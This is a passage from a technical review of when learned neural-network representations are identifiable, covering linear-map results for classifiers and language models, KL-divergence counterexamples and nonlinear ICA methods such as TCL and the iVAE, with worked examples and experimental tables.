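The argument requires that h′ and c′ are permitted, and fixing the number of features may rule them out. Even then, the data and predictions don't settle claims about single features, because for any invertible map T, the encoder T ∘ h with the head c ∘ T⁻¹ has the same number of features and gives the same predictions. If the head has to be linear, T can still be any invertible matrix.

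Other restrictions do help. For example, if every permitted head gives different outputs for different representations, the predictions determine whether mirroring an image changes its representation. When mirroring doesn't change the prediction, it can't have changed the representation either. But a classifier usually has to give many different images the same answer, and a head that does so can also discard differences between their representations.

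Sevetlidis applied the construction to OfficeHome, a collection of object pictures in four visual styles. A probe identified the style from the original features with 66.7% accuracy. Appending the style label to the features raised the probe's accuracy to 100% and changed none of the object predictions. Both results follow from the construction, so they illustrate the theorem but do not show what ordinary training does.

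Independently trained networks give more natural evidence. Sevetlidis reports pairs of networks, trained on coloured handwritten digits, that disagreed on only about 2% of predictions. The geometry of their representations was similar but not identical, scoring between 0.86 and 0.89 on centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that equals 1 if two representations match up to rotation and overall scale.

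### Matched performance on Waterbirds

The most informative experiment uses Waterbirds, a data set for classifying birds as waterbirds or landbirds, shown against backgrounds of water or land. Sevetlidis started each network from the same kind of pre-trained image model, gave it a linear head, and trained ten seeds per method. Besides plain training, the methods included two bottlenecks that limit the information in the features, a penalty on features that change when the image is altered, and contrastive training, which makes the features of images in the same class more similar. For each seed, Sevetlidis picked the version of each other method whose validation accuracy and loss were closest to those of plain training.

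The table gives averages over the ten seeds. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the network is least accurate. The background probe predicts the background from the features, and chance accuracy is 50%. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Background probe | Effective rank |
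|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.7% | 59.0% | 88.7% | 35.7 |
| Deterministic bottleneck | 88.3% | 55.2% | 82.1% | 1.9 |
| Variational bottleneck | 88.8% | 54.5% | 85.5% | 1.8 |
| Penalty on changes | 89.0% | 63.1% | 89.3% | 20.8 |
| Contrastive | 88.8% | 60.0% | 89.3% | 18.7 |

Test accuracy varied by little more than one percentage point, while effective rank differed by a factor of almost 20. The background always remained easy to recover. Even a sixth method, which trained the network to hide the background, lowered the probe's accuracy by only 0.4 points. The two bottlenecks made the background somewhat harder to recover, but their worst-group accuracy was no better. This fits the distinction between information a probe can decode and information the head uses. The worst-group figures had standard deviations of about 8 to 12 points across seeds, so their ranking is unreliable.

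These networks have similar accuracy but don't make identical predictions, so they don't lie in a single fiber. Sevetlidis also trained them with different objectives, which contributed to their differences. The experiment shows that accuracy reveals little about the representation, but it doesn't show that two hospitals using the same training recipe would end up with different features.

### Does training choose among the solutions?

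One objection is that training doesn't pick at random among equally good solutions. Most of the alternatives above look contrived, and gradient descent may never find them. Gresele and colleagues make a related point about the process that generates the data. In the Darmois solution, each observed variable depends on only some of the features, and in the detour through Gaussian values, the new mixing function must be tailored to the factors' distribution. They propose excluding such solutions by requiring that small changes in different factors move the data in perpendicular directions. According to Buchholz and colleagues, several studies found that VAE training favours this property, which may explain why VAEs often learn meaningful features.

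However, an ordinary rotation of Gaussian factors is not a contrived alternative. If the mixing function stretches all directions equally, the original and rotated factors meet the right-angle requirement equally well, so that requirement can't be used to choose between them.

Some direct evidence suggests that training can be consistent without a theorem to guarantee it. In *I Don't Need u*, Willetts and Paige (2021) repeatedly retrained three kinds of VAE on image data. One received side information, such as class labels, which makes its features provably identifiable under ideal conditions. Another learned clusters from the data alone, and the third was an ordinary VAE. The clustering model was as consistent across runs as the one with side information, and the ordinary VAE was only slightly worse. Willetts and Paige acknowledge that the usual measures of consistency may partly explain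 this result. It doesn't directly contradict the result of Locatello and colleagues, who compared each run with known factors rather than with other runs.

Sevetlidis's framework can accommodate the objection. If training always selects the same pair (h, c) from a fiber, the properties of that h are well defined, but they are determined by the predictions and the training procedure together. A claim about feature 3 then needs evidence about the procedure. Researchers would have to retrain from different starting weights and data orders, check that the runs fit equally well, and compare individual features using a score such as MCC. For the claim to cover other architectures, they would have to vary those too, because Willetts and Paige expect different architectures to converge on different features.

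Agreement between runs would still not show that the features match the world. Testing whether they do requires known factors or an experiment that changes one factor at a time. For example, a pathology laboratory could scan the same slides on two machines and check whether only the features thought to represent the scanner change.

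## Models identifiable up to a linear map: classifiers, contrastive learners and language models

The predictions of a model with a linear head can determine its representation at most up to an invertible linear map, because the head can compensate for any such map. Roeder and colleagues proved that the predictions do determine the representation up to such a map for a large family of models, including image classifiers, some contrastive learners, and language models such as GPT-2. The proof doesn't assume that generating factors exist, so it shows that the models' representations agree with each other without showing that they correspond to the world.

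### One formula for three kinds of model

Each model in the family has two parts. The encoder h turns an input x into M features, and another function w turns each possible answer y into a vector of the same length. The model scores an answer by the dot product h(x) · w(y) and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x, S) = exp(h(x) · w(y)) / Σ exp(h(x) · w(y′)),

where the sum runs over all candidate answers y′ in a set S.

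In a classifier, S contains all the classes. The encoder is everything up to the last hidden layer, and w(y) holds the final layer's weights for class y.

Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) needs no labels. The model learns to pick the next patch of an image from a set S that contains that patch and distractors. Here x is the earlier patches and y is a candidate patch. The function w is itself a neural network, because the candidates are images.

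A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The input x is the text so far, S is the vocabulary, h(x) is the output of the last transformer layer, and w(y) is the entry for token y in a lookup table. Roeder and colleagues note that word2vec, a method for learning word vectors, falls outside the family because it applies a further nonlinear function to the score.

### Why equal predictions imply a linear match

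Suppose that two models, (h′, w′) and (h*, w*), give the same probabilities for every input. The proof has four steps:

1. Take two answers a and b. Their probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels in the ratio: p(a | x, S) / p(b | x, S) = exp(h(x) · w(a)) / exp(h(x) · w(b)).
2. This ratio is the same in both models. Taking logarithms gives (w′(a) − w′(b)) · h′(x) = (w*(a) − w*(b)) · h*(x).
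3. Repeat this for M pairs of answers. Write the differences between answer vectors as the columns of two M × M matrices, L′ and L*. The M equations become L′ᵀ h′(x) = L*ᵀ h*(x).
4. If both matrices are invertible, h′(x) = (L* L′⁻¹)ᵀ h*(x).

The encoders may be highly nonlinear functions of x, but the equations are linear in their outputs. The matrix in the last step depends only on the answers, so the same linear map works for every input for which those answers are available. This map may still mix all the features of one model into each feature of the other, so the result is too weak to support a claim about a single feature, such as feature 3.

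Roeder and colleagues state that an invertible matrix also relates the answer vectors w′(y) and w*(y). This is slightly too strong, because only the differences between answer vectors have to be related linearly. Adding the same vector to every w(y) changes all the scores for an input by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but a matrix cannot generally undo the shift. The result for the encoder is unaffected.

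### The diversity condition

L′ and L* must be invertible, a requirement Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. It requires M linearly independent differences between answer vectors, and so at least M + 1 answers.

For example, suppose that a network with two features classifies tissue as tumour or healthy, with w(tumour) = (1, 0) and w(healthy) = (0, 0). Then

p(tumour | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z₁)),

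and z₂ has no effect. It could encode the scanner, the square of z₁ or pure noise. Adding a class with the vector (2, 0) wouldn't help, because all the differences would still point along the first axis. A class with the vector (0, 1) would satisfy the condition.

The condition fails in some common cases. Waterbirds has two classes, so even identical predictions would determine only one weighted sum of the features. That helps explain how Sevetlidis's networks could have similar accuracy but very different effective ranks. The predictions of a network trained only to distinguish five cancer types could determine at most four directions. When trained on the standard ImageNet data, ResNet-50 has 2,048 features but only 1,000 classes. GPT-2, by contrast, has about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 features.

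Having enough answers is necessary but not sufficient, because the differences must also be linearly independent. Roeder and colleagues argue that random starting weights make them independent with probability one. Training could still leave them almost dependent, and then L′⁻¹ would magnify any small mismatch between the models' predictions.

### Models of different sizes

The theorem also requires both models to have the same number of features, so it doesn't cover comparing a small language model with a large one. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes both this requirement and the diversity condition.

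They did so by ignoring the parts of a representation that cannot affect the probabilities. If a direction is at right angles to every difference between answer vectors, moving h(x) along it changes no prediction. Let F be the space that the representations span, let G be the space that the differences span, and let G⊥ contain all directions at right angles to G. The effective complexity of the model is

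dim F − dim(F ∩ G⊥).

The tumour classifier has two features but an effective complexity of one, because its second feature never matters.

Marconato and colleagues proved that models that assign the same probabilities must have the same effective complexity. An invertible linear map relates their representations once the irrelevant parts are projected out. A model with three features can therefore be equivalent to one with two. The theorem does not restrict what the larger model encodes in the direction that has no effect on its output.

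This matters for the many linear patterns that researchers have found in language models. In some models, for example, the step from the representation of "easy" to that of "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same next-token probabilities or in none of them. For the question "Is the text written in English?", one such property is that a flat boundary separates the texts for which "yes" is the most likely next token from those for which "no" is. Parallel steps in one model's full representation may be absent from an equivalent model's, because the two can differ arbitrarily in the directions that don't affect the output.

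### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved that a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions of separately trained networks does not imply that their representations match nearly linearly. The KL divergence of p′ from p is the average of log(p(y | x) / p′(y | x)) when the answers follow p. Ordinary training on labelled data is designed to make the model's divergence from the data small.

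A small case shows how their construction works. Suppose model A represents images of cats, dogs, ships and trucks by the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each class vector points in the same direction as its images and has length ρ. Model B is the same except that dogs and ships, and their class vectors, have swapped places. No linear map turns A's representation into B's, because it would have to keep cats and ships opposite each other, as they are in A, but in B they are at right angles. With equally many images per class, the best linear fit explains only half the variance.

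The length ρ affects the probabilities but not the representations. At ρ = 3, both models give the correct class a probability of 91%, and the KL divergence between them is 0.13. At ρ = 10, the probability rises to 99.99% and the divergence falls below 0.0005. The models differ only in which wrong answers are more likely, and KL divergence gives very little weight to unlikely answers.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated a more extreme version. As they raised the length from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the representations never exceeded 0.001. They also proved that if every training input has just one label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to zero loss with representations that are far from linearly related. With such labels, a model can always reduce its loss by lengthening its class vectors, so no finite model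 is optimal and the exact theorem, which requires two optimal models, does not apply.

Something similar happened with image classifiers trained with two features on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one network, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another, between the cars and the horses. The networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. This is good evidence that similar performance doesn't guarantee similar representations. It is weaker evidence about whether a small KL divergence does, because the divergence between these networks was about 1.1, higher than in any of the simulated pairs. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions may also make such rearrangements unusually common.

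Nielsen and colleagues propose a different measure, the log-likelihood variance distance, which takes unlikely answers seriously. Fix a reference answer y₀, and let s(y) be the standard deviation, across inputs, of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x). The main part of the distance compares the rescaled log-probabilities of the two models:

SD over x of [log p(y | x) / s(y) − log p′(y | x) / s′(y)].

The distance is the largest such value over the answers, or the largest value of a similar term with inputs and answers swapped, whichever is greater. Two further terms with a small weight compare the scales themselves. In the four-class example, increasing ρ multiplies all the log-ratios by the same factor. Dividing by s(y) cancels that factor, so the distance doesn't shrink.

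If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of features. The measure is zero for a perfect match and close to one for unrelated representations, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), or about 0.00065 for 768 features. The CIFAR-10 networks had only two features, but the distance between them was still too large for the bound to be useful. In experiments on artificial data, however, wider networks had both smaller distances and more similar representations, even where the bound was uninformative.

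### Layers further from the output

The results so far concern the last layer before the dot product. Nelson and colleagues extended them to earlier layers and to models with nonlinear heads, such as autoencoders. Let h now be the part of the network up to the layer of interest, and let the head c be the rest. If two optimal models must have the same outputs, then c(h(x)) = c′(h′(x)). Undoing c′ gives

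h′(x) = T(h(x)), with T = c′⁻¹ ∘ c.

How closely the representations agree depends on how much T distorts distances. A head is locally bi-Lipschitz with constant 1 + L if, for any two nearby representations a and b,

‖a − b‖ / (1 + L) ≤ ‖c(a) − c(b)‖ ≤ (1 + L) ‖a − b‖.

With L = 0, the head preserves small distances exactly. If both heads satisfy the inequality, T stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². Mathematicians have proved that a map that nearly preserves distances must be close to a rigid map. The two encoders therefore agree up to a rigid map, with an error of at most

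ε = kΔ√(2L + L²),

where Δ is the largest distance between two representations and k depends only on the number of features. The proof also requires smooth, invertible heads and representations that fill a convex region.

The bound is very loose. For three features, k is about 18.8, so ε is smaller than Δ only if L is below about 0.0014, which means the heads could change small distances by at most 0.14%. The constant doesn't get smaller with more features, and real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. The theorem is more useful as a prediction that encoders agree better when their heads distort distances less.

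Nelson and colleagues tested this prediction on 60 pairs of small autoencoders with two features, trained on handwritten digits. They controlled the distortion by changing the activation function, and excluded 11 pairs that reconstructed the images poorly. The disagreement left after the best rigid alignment fell as the estimated L fell. They also cite evidence that common techniques such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, push networks towards preserving distances.

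The theorem applies only if optimal models produce the same outputs, which still has to be justified. For a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, the output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all complete images compatible with the visible parts, so every optimal model must produce it. This holds even though the average is an imperfect reconstruction.

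For language models, Nelson and colleagues treat the last-layer representation as the shared output, but optimal models share it only up to a linear map, which can itself distort distances. The argument works if the head is extended to output the logarithms of the probability ratios, which optimal models share exactly, and if the bi-Lipschitz bound holds for this extended head.

### How closely trained networks agree

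Roeder and colleagues first tested their theorem on a simulated problem with 18 classes and two features that met all its conditions. After about 4,000 training steps, a linear map aligned two separately trained networks almost perfectly. They then trained CPC models with 64 features on CIFAR-10, where linear similarity increased with longer training, more data and wider networks. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found more similarity in the last layer than in three earlier ones. This fits the theory, although the original theorem doesn't cover the four models because they have different numbers of features.

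In 2026, Nelson and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of pre-trained models. The models included the small language model Pythia-160M, two pairs of masked autoencoders, and the image classifier ResNet-18. For each pair, they aligned one representation with the other and measured the average remaining distance between the two representations of the same input. The table gives this error as a fraction of the largest distance between any two inputs. The permutations allow sign flips, and the rigid maps allow one overall change of scale.

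| Pair of models | Permutation | Rigid map | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Matching individual features worked worst for every pair, so the networks had not simply learned the same features in a different order. Applying ICA to each representation before matching removed part of the difference. A linear map is expected to have lower error than a rigid one because it has more freedom, but for the masked autoencoders its error was lower by a factor of two to three, which suggests that these models differ by more than a rotation.

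Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of the language models excellent, but their numbers give only limited support for this. Pythia's error under a linear map was about three times that of the masked autoencoders, even though the exact linear theorem covers Pythia's last layer and not theirs. The error is given as a fraction of the largest distance, which is hard to interpret because a few unusual inputs can make that distance very large. The error for two unrelated representations would have been a helpful comparison. The inputs also came from the models' training data, so agreement on new inputs could be lower.

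### When the linear match extends to the generating factors

To conclude that a representation also matches the generating factors, researchers have to make assumptions about how the data arose. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, did this for contrastive learning. The encoder learns to give similar representations to a positive pair, such as two crops of one photograph, and dissimilar ones to other images. With a positive pair x and x̃, other images x⁻ and a constant τ, the standard InfoNCE loss is the average of

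−log [ exp(h(x) · h(x̃)/τ) / (exp(h(x) · h(x̃)/τ) + Σ exp(h(x) · h(x⁻)/τ)) ].

Zimmermann and colleagues assume that the factors u are spread evenly over a sphere of radius one and that different factor values give different images. They also assume that the factors ũ of the second view follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around u, with density proportional to exp(κ u · ũ). This is roughly a bell curve on the sphere that spreads equally in all directions and gets narrower as κ grows.

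The proof first shows that, with unlimited other images, the loss measures how well the model reproduces the distribution of ũ given u. A sufficiently flexible encoder that minimises the loss reproduces it exactly, which means that

h(x) · h(x̃) = τκ u · ũ.

The encoder therefore preserves all dot products up to a constant. On a sphere, the only maps that do this are rotations and reflections, combined with an overall change of scale, so the representation matches the factors up to such a map.

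The assumption about positive pairs is the hardest to defend. If someone creates the second view by changing an image's colours, the colour factors vary a lot and the shape factors not at all. Nelson and colleagues point out that nobody can check this assumption without access to the true factors. Zimmermann and colleagues also proved that factors in a convex region, such as a box, can be recovered up to an affine map if the loss uses the same measure of distance as the process that generates the pairs. In their simulations, the learned features stayed close to an affine map of the true factors even when the assumed and true distributions differed severely.

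Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved a similar result for ordinary classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. They assume that each class y has a central vector v_y on a sphere and that the factors of its images follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around it. Bayes' rule shows why this helps. If all classes are equally common, the probability of class y for an image with factors u is

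p(y | x) = exp(κ v_y · u) / Σ exp(κ v_y′ · u).

This is the formula of Roeder and colleagues, with u as the representation and κv_y as the class vectors. An encoder that outputs the true factors is therefore optimal. If the central vectors are numerous and spread out enough to satisfy the diversity condition, the earlier proof shows that every other optimal encoder is a linear function of this one.

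Reizinger and colleagues also proved a version of the result in which every training image has its own label, shared only with altered copies of that image. A classifier can therefore recover the factors even when the labels don't name them or mean anything to people.

In simulations with 5 factors, 100 classes and κ = 10, a linear map from the learned features explained 99.8% of the variance in the true factors. This fell to 82.1% with 20 factors, and to 65.5% when κ rose to 50, which packs the images of each class tightly around its centre. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that this tight packing makes learning harder. Another possible reason, based on the result of Nielsen and colleagues, is that tight clusters make the labels almost certain, which leaves little information about how the classes are arranged.

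Their tests on image benchmarks are harder to interpret. They trained networks to classify objects by category, then predicted other factors, such as an object's size and position, from a weighted sum of the learned features. For a convolutional network, the correlations between predicted and true values ranged from 0.71 to 0.99. On the Shapes3D data set, the correlation for object size was 0.99, compared with 0.21 using raw pixels.

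The theorem cannot explain all of these successes. In dSprites, another of the data sets, the categories are three shapes, so the predictions could determine at most two directions among the network's 512 features. Yet the features also revealed each shape's size and both coordinates of its position, with correlations of at least 0.92. The raw pixels already gave a correlation of 0.92 for each coordinate, so the network may have kept information that its task didn't require it to discard.

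## Models identifiable feature by feature through side information or independence

Extra knowledge can rule out the blending of features that linear identifiability still allows. Some methods use an auxiliary variable, an observed quantity that changes the distribution of the generating factors, such as the time of a measurement or the hospital that made it. Others restrict the form of the model and assume the factors are independent.

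### What a second hospital adds

Suppose two factors, u₁ and u₂, are Gaussian and independent, each with variance 1 at hospital A. The rotated features (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and (u₁ + u₂)/√2 are then also independent with variance 1, so the data from A fit either pair equally well. At hospital B, u₁ has variance 4 and u₂ still has variance 1. The factors are still independent there, but the rotated features have a correlation of 0.6. Requiring independent features at both hospitals therefore rules out this rotation.

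This works only if the variances change by different ratios. If both rose to 4, the rotated features would be independent at B too. The mixing function must also be the same at both hospitals, so the argument fails if a scanner distorts images only at B, unless the scanner's setting counts as one of the factors.

Let a be the auxiliary variable, here the hospital. (Most papers write u for the auxiliary variable and z for the factors, so they write the model p(x | u) p(u | a) below as p(x | z) p(z | u).) The factors need to be independent only among cases with the same a. They may be dependent overall, for example if hospital B has both darker stains and more advanced cancers.

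### Time-contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a method for time series, with the first general identifiability proof for nonlinear ICA. Time-contrastive learning (TCL) has three steps:

1. Divide a recording into segments, for example of equal length.
2. Label every data point with the number of its segment.
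3. Train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single data point, and keep its last hidden layer as the representation h(x).

To tell the segments apart, the classifier has to pick up how the distribution of the data changes over time. In the model of Hyvärinen and Morioka, only the factors' distributions change. In segment τ, factor i has the log-density

log p_τ(uᵢ) = λᵢ(τ) q(uᵢ) − log Zᵢ(τ),

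where q is a fixed function, λᵢ(τ) is a coefficient that varies between segments, and Zᵢ(τ) makes the density integrate to one. With q(u) = −u²/2, for example, the factor is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/λᵢ(τ).

The log-density of the data also contains a term for how the mixing function stretches space around x. That term is very hard to compute but is the same in every segment, so it cancels when we compare segment τ with segment 1:

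log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x) = Σ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)] q(uᵢ) + a constant for each segment.

An optimal classifier computes the same difference, up to a constant, as a weighted sum of its features h(x). Writing the equations for all segments together gives

L q(u) = W h(x) + β,

where L contains the changes in the coefficients and W contains the classifier's weights. If L has rank n, the number of factors, then q(u) is an invertible linear function of h(x). Linear ICA can then remove the remaining mixing.

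That last step requires the quantities q(uᵢ) to be independent over all the data that ICA uses. If two factors tend to have high variance in the same segments, their squares are correlated over the whole recording, even though the factors are independent within each segment. The method also returns q(uᵢ) instead of uᵢ, so it gives only the square of a Gaussian factor with changing variance. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the data still determine the factor's sign, but warn that the procedure for finding it may be very difficult to implement.

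In a simulation with 20 factors, TCL recovered q(uᵢ) reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, while the three comparison methods failed. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened as the mixing became more nonlinear.

A user can check that there are at least n + 1 segments and that W has rank n, which it must have if the theorem's conditions hold. Whether the mixing stays the same is harder to check. In brain recordings from nine volunteers, a classifier trained to distinguish the segments of all sessions mainly learned artefacts that differed between sessions. Hyvärinen and Morioka therefore gave each session its own final layer.

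### The identifiable VAE

TCL learns features but not a model of the data. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, built the auxiliary variable into a variational autoencoder, which they call iVAE. Their model has two parts:

p(x, u | a) = p(x | u) p(u | a).

The first part says that x = g(u) + noise, where the noise is independent of the factors. The mixing function g can be any injective function, meaning that different factor values never give the same noise-free data. The second part, the prior, says that the n factors are independent given a and that each follows an exponential family:

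p(u | a) = Πᵢ [Qᵢ(uᵢ) / Zᵢ(a)] exp( Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(uᵢ) λᵢⱼ(a) ).

Each factor has k sufficient statistics Tᵢⱼ. Their coefficients λᵢⱼ(a) depend on the auxiliary variable, while Qᵢ does not. For a Gaussian factor with mean μ and variance σ², k = 2, the statistics are u and u², and their coefficients are μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²).

The encoder q(u | x, a) outputs a distribution over the factors. Training maximises the average of

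log p(x, u | a) − log q(u | x, a),

with u drawn from the encoder's distribution. This average equals log p(x | a) minus the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the exact distribution of u given x and a. It is therefore a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and the two are equal when the encoder is exact. An ordinary VAE has the same objective without a. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible encoder and perfect optimisation, training finds the true model up to the indeterminacy in their identifiability theorem. Because a is an input to the encoder, anyone who uses the features later has to know a for each new case.

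### The proof in two steps

Suppose a second model, with factors z, gives the same distribution p(x | a) for every a. The noise blurs both models' noise-free distributions in the same way. Under a mild condition on the noise, this blurring is reversible, so the noise-free distributions must also be the same.

The first step shows that the sufficient statistics match linearly. Take the logarithm of both densities and subtract the equation for a reference value a₀. Everything that depends only on x cancels, including the stretching term. For each other value aₗ, this leaves

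[λ(aₗ) − λ(a₀)] · T(u) = [λ̃(aₗ) − λ̃(a₀)] · T̃(z) + bₗ,

where the tilde marks the second model and bₗ is a constant. T(u) has nk entries, so solving for it takes nk equations, and therefore nk + 1 values of a. If the differences λ(aₗ) − λ(a₀) are linearly independent, the solution is

T(u) = A T̃(z) + c,

and A turns out to be invertible. This is the argument of Roeder and colleagues with values of a in place of answers, and the independence requirement corresponds to their diversity condition.

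The second step shows that each feature matches one factor. Every entry of T(u) depends on a single factor, so its second derivative with respect to two different factors is zero. Khemakhem and colleagues take this derivative of both sides of the equation. If k is at least 2 and the functions are smooth enough, the right-hand side can be zero only if no feature in z depends on more than one factor. Each feature is then an invertible function of one factor. For k = 1, a different proof gives the same conclusion if the statistic is not monotonic, as with u².

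### Two Gaussian factors and five hospitals

With two Gaussian factors whose means and variances both change, n = 2 and k = 2, so the theorem requires five values of a. The table gives five that work. The last column lists the changes in the coefficients of u₁, u₁², u₂ and u₂².

| Hospital | Mean of u₁ | Variance of u₁ | Mean of u₂ | Variance of u₂ | λ(a) − λ(a₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | reference |
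| a₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| a₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | (0, ¼, 0, 0) |
| a₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| a₄ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | (0, 0, 0, ¼) |

The four differences are linearly independent, so the first step of the proof gives

u₁ = αz₁ + βz₁² + γz₂ + δz₂² + c.

u₁² is also a weighted sum of z₁, z₁², z₂ and z₂², plus a constant. If β or δ were not zero, squaring the expression for u₁ would produce a fourth power, and if α and γ were both non-zero, it would produce a term in z₁z₂. The sum contains neither. So u₁ is a multiple of z₁ or of z₂, plus a constant, and by the same reasoning u₂ is a multiple of the other one, plus a constant. The two models therefore agree up to permutation, scaling and shifts, however complicated the mixing function is.

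Real hospitals don't need to differ in such a regular pattern, because coefficients chosen independently at random satisfy the condition with probability one. The theorem shows that five suitable values are enough, but it doesn't show that fewer would fail.

### When only the means change

Suppose instead that both variances are 1 at every hospital and only the means μ(a) differ. Each hospital's factors then form a round cloud centred on μ(a). A rotation R turns it into another round cloud, centred on Rμ(a), that the model also permits. The same rotation works for every hospital, so data from more hospitals cannot rule it out. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that for Gaussian factors of this kind, the linear indeterminacy never reduces to a permutation.

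The same problem arises if the variances change but always stay equal to each other. In pathology, the spread of the factors would have to differ between centres, by a different ratio for each factor, because differences in average stain strength alone would not be enough.

### How well the iVAE recovers factors

In one simulation, Khemakhem and colleagues used two Gaussian factors and five segments, as in the worked example. The iVAE recovered the factors, while an ordinary VAE left them mixed. The researchers describe the remaining differences between the recovered and true factors as a rotation and a sign flip, but the theorem allows only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, which swap factors or flip their signs.

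With five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 samples, the iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while three kinds of VAE without the auxiliary variable did much worse. The theorem requires only 11 segments for k = 2. The iVAE also did slightly better than TCL on similar data. Its advantage was larger in a test where a single variable was enough to identify the segment, and TCL classified the segments accurately without separating the factors. All these data met the theorem's assumptions by design, so the results show that training can find the solution when the assumptions hold.

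The published paper also claimed identifiability for discrete observations, but Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. Discrete data cannot come from an injective function of continuous factors, so the theorem doesn't cover text.

A user can partly check the assumption about nk + 1 values by counting the values of a and examining the trained model's coefficients. If the true coefficient differences are linearly independent, those of any perfectly fitting model must be too, so nearly dependent differences in the trained model are a warning sign. So is dependence between the learned features among cases with the same a. Neither test can establish that the mixing function is the same for every a.

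### Conditional energy-based models

*ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) removes the requirement that factors be independent given a. It models the data directly as p(x | a) = exp(−h(x) · w(a)) / Z(a), where h and w are neural networks. This resembles the formula of Roeder and colleagues, but gives the probability of the input instead of the answer. With M features, M + 1 suitable values of a give linear identifiability. For the features to match up to permutation, scaling and shifts, they must either be non-negative and take all non-negative values, or enter the formula together with their squares, which requires 2M + 1 values of a. If true factors exist, they may depend on one another, as long as a only modifies each factor separately. Across 20 random initialisations on three image data sets, the features were more consistent than those of a model without a. They also classified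 two unseen CIFAR-10 classes with 64% accuracy, against 52% without a. Khemakhem and colleagues credit identifiability for this gain, but their model had also seen the labels of the other eight classes, which may have helped directly. As with the iVAE, a user can check the number of values of a and the rank of the learned w(a).

### Doing without the auxiliary variable

Many datasets lack a suitable auxiliary variable. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, replace it with a hidden category. They assume that the factors form clusters, following a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and that the mixing function is piecewise affine, like a ReLU network. The user doesn't have to know which cluster a data point belongs to, or even how many clusters there are.

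Within a small region, a piecewise affine function is an affine map, so the data there look like part of an affinely transformed Gaussian mixture. The density of a Gaussian mixture is so smooth that its values in one small region determine it everywhere. Two models that fit the data well must therefore have factor distributions that agree up to an affine map.

If we further assume that the mixing function is continuous and injective, the data also determine it up to an affine map. To get a match up to permutation, scaling and shifts, the factors must be independent within each cluster, and each factor's variance must change by a different ratio between some two clusters. The example of hospitals A and B fits this case, except that the hospital is now hidden.

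Some form of injectivity is essential. Suppose one factor has three equally common clusters with equal variance, centred on −2, −1 and 3, and the mixing function is |u|. Moving the middle cluster from −1 to 1 gives the same data, but no affine map turns the first set of clusters into the second.

With a single cluster, the model is an ordinary VAE with a ReLU decoder, and Kivva and colleagues show that it is identifiable up to ordinary rotations and reflections of its Gaussian factors. The ReLU decoder rules out the rotation whose angle varies smoothly with distance from the origin, because that rotation isn't piecewise affine.

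In exchange, the result of Kivva and colleagues covers a much smaller class of mixing functions than the iVAE theorem, which allows any injective function. They show that their result fails for arbitrary mixing functions, even if the factors form Gaussian clusters. A ReLU network can closely approximate a smooth function, but their theorems concern exact fits, so they don't rule out two close approximations with different features. Kivva and colleagues acknowledge that piecewise affine mixing may be unrealistic for real-world problems. Their theorems also concern the likelihood itself, whereas VAEs maximise only a lower bound on it.

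The results help explain why Willetts and Paige found a clustering VAE as consistent across runs as one with side information. Kivva and colleagues trained another clustering model with a ReLU network ten times on handwritten digits. The MCC between runs was 0.70 when they compared features directly and 0.91 after a linear alignment. This is stronger evidence for identifiability up to an affine map than for a match between individual features.

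A user can check whether the fitted clusters have different variance ratios and whether the features are independent within each cluster, but can't determine from the fitted model whether the real mixing function is piecewise affine.

### An ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA

Nelson and colleagues use a simpler method. They train a plain autoencoder, with regularisation such as weight decay to limit how much the decoder distorts distances. They then whiten its features and apply linear ICA. By their first theorem, described earlier, such autoencoders agree approximately up to a rigid map. Two further theorems concern what ICA does with the remaining rotation.

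Theorem 2 is about agreement between runs. If the original features agree up to an invertible linear map with an error of at most ε, the features after whitening and ICA agree up to a signed permutation, with an error of at most

Kε + K′ε².

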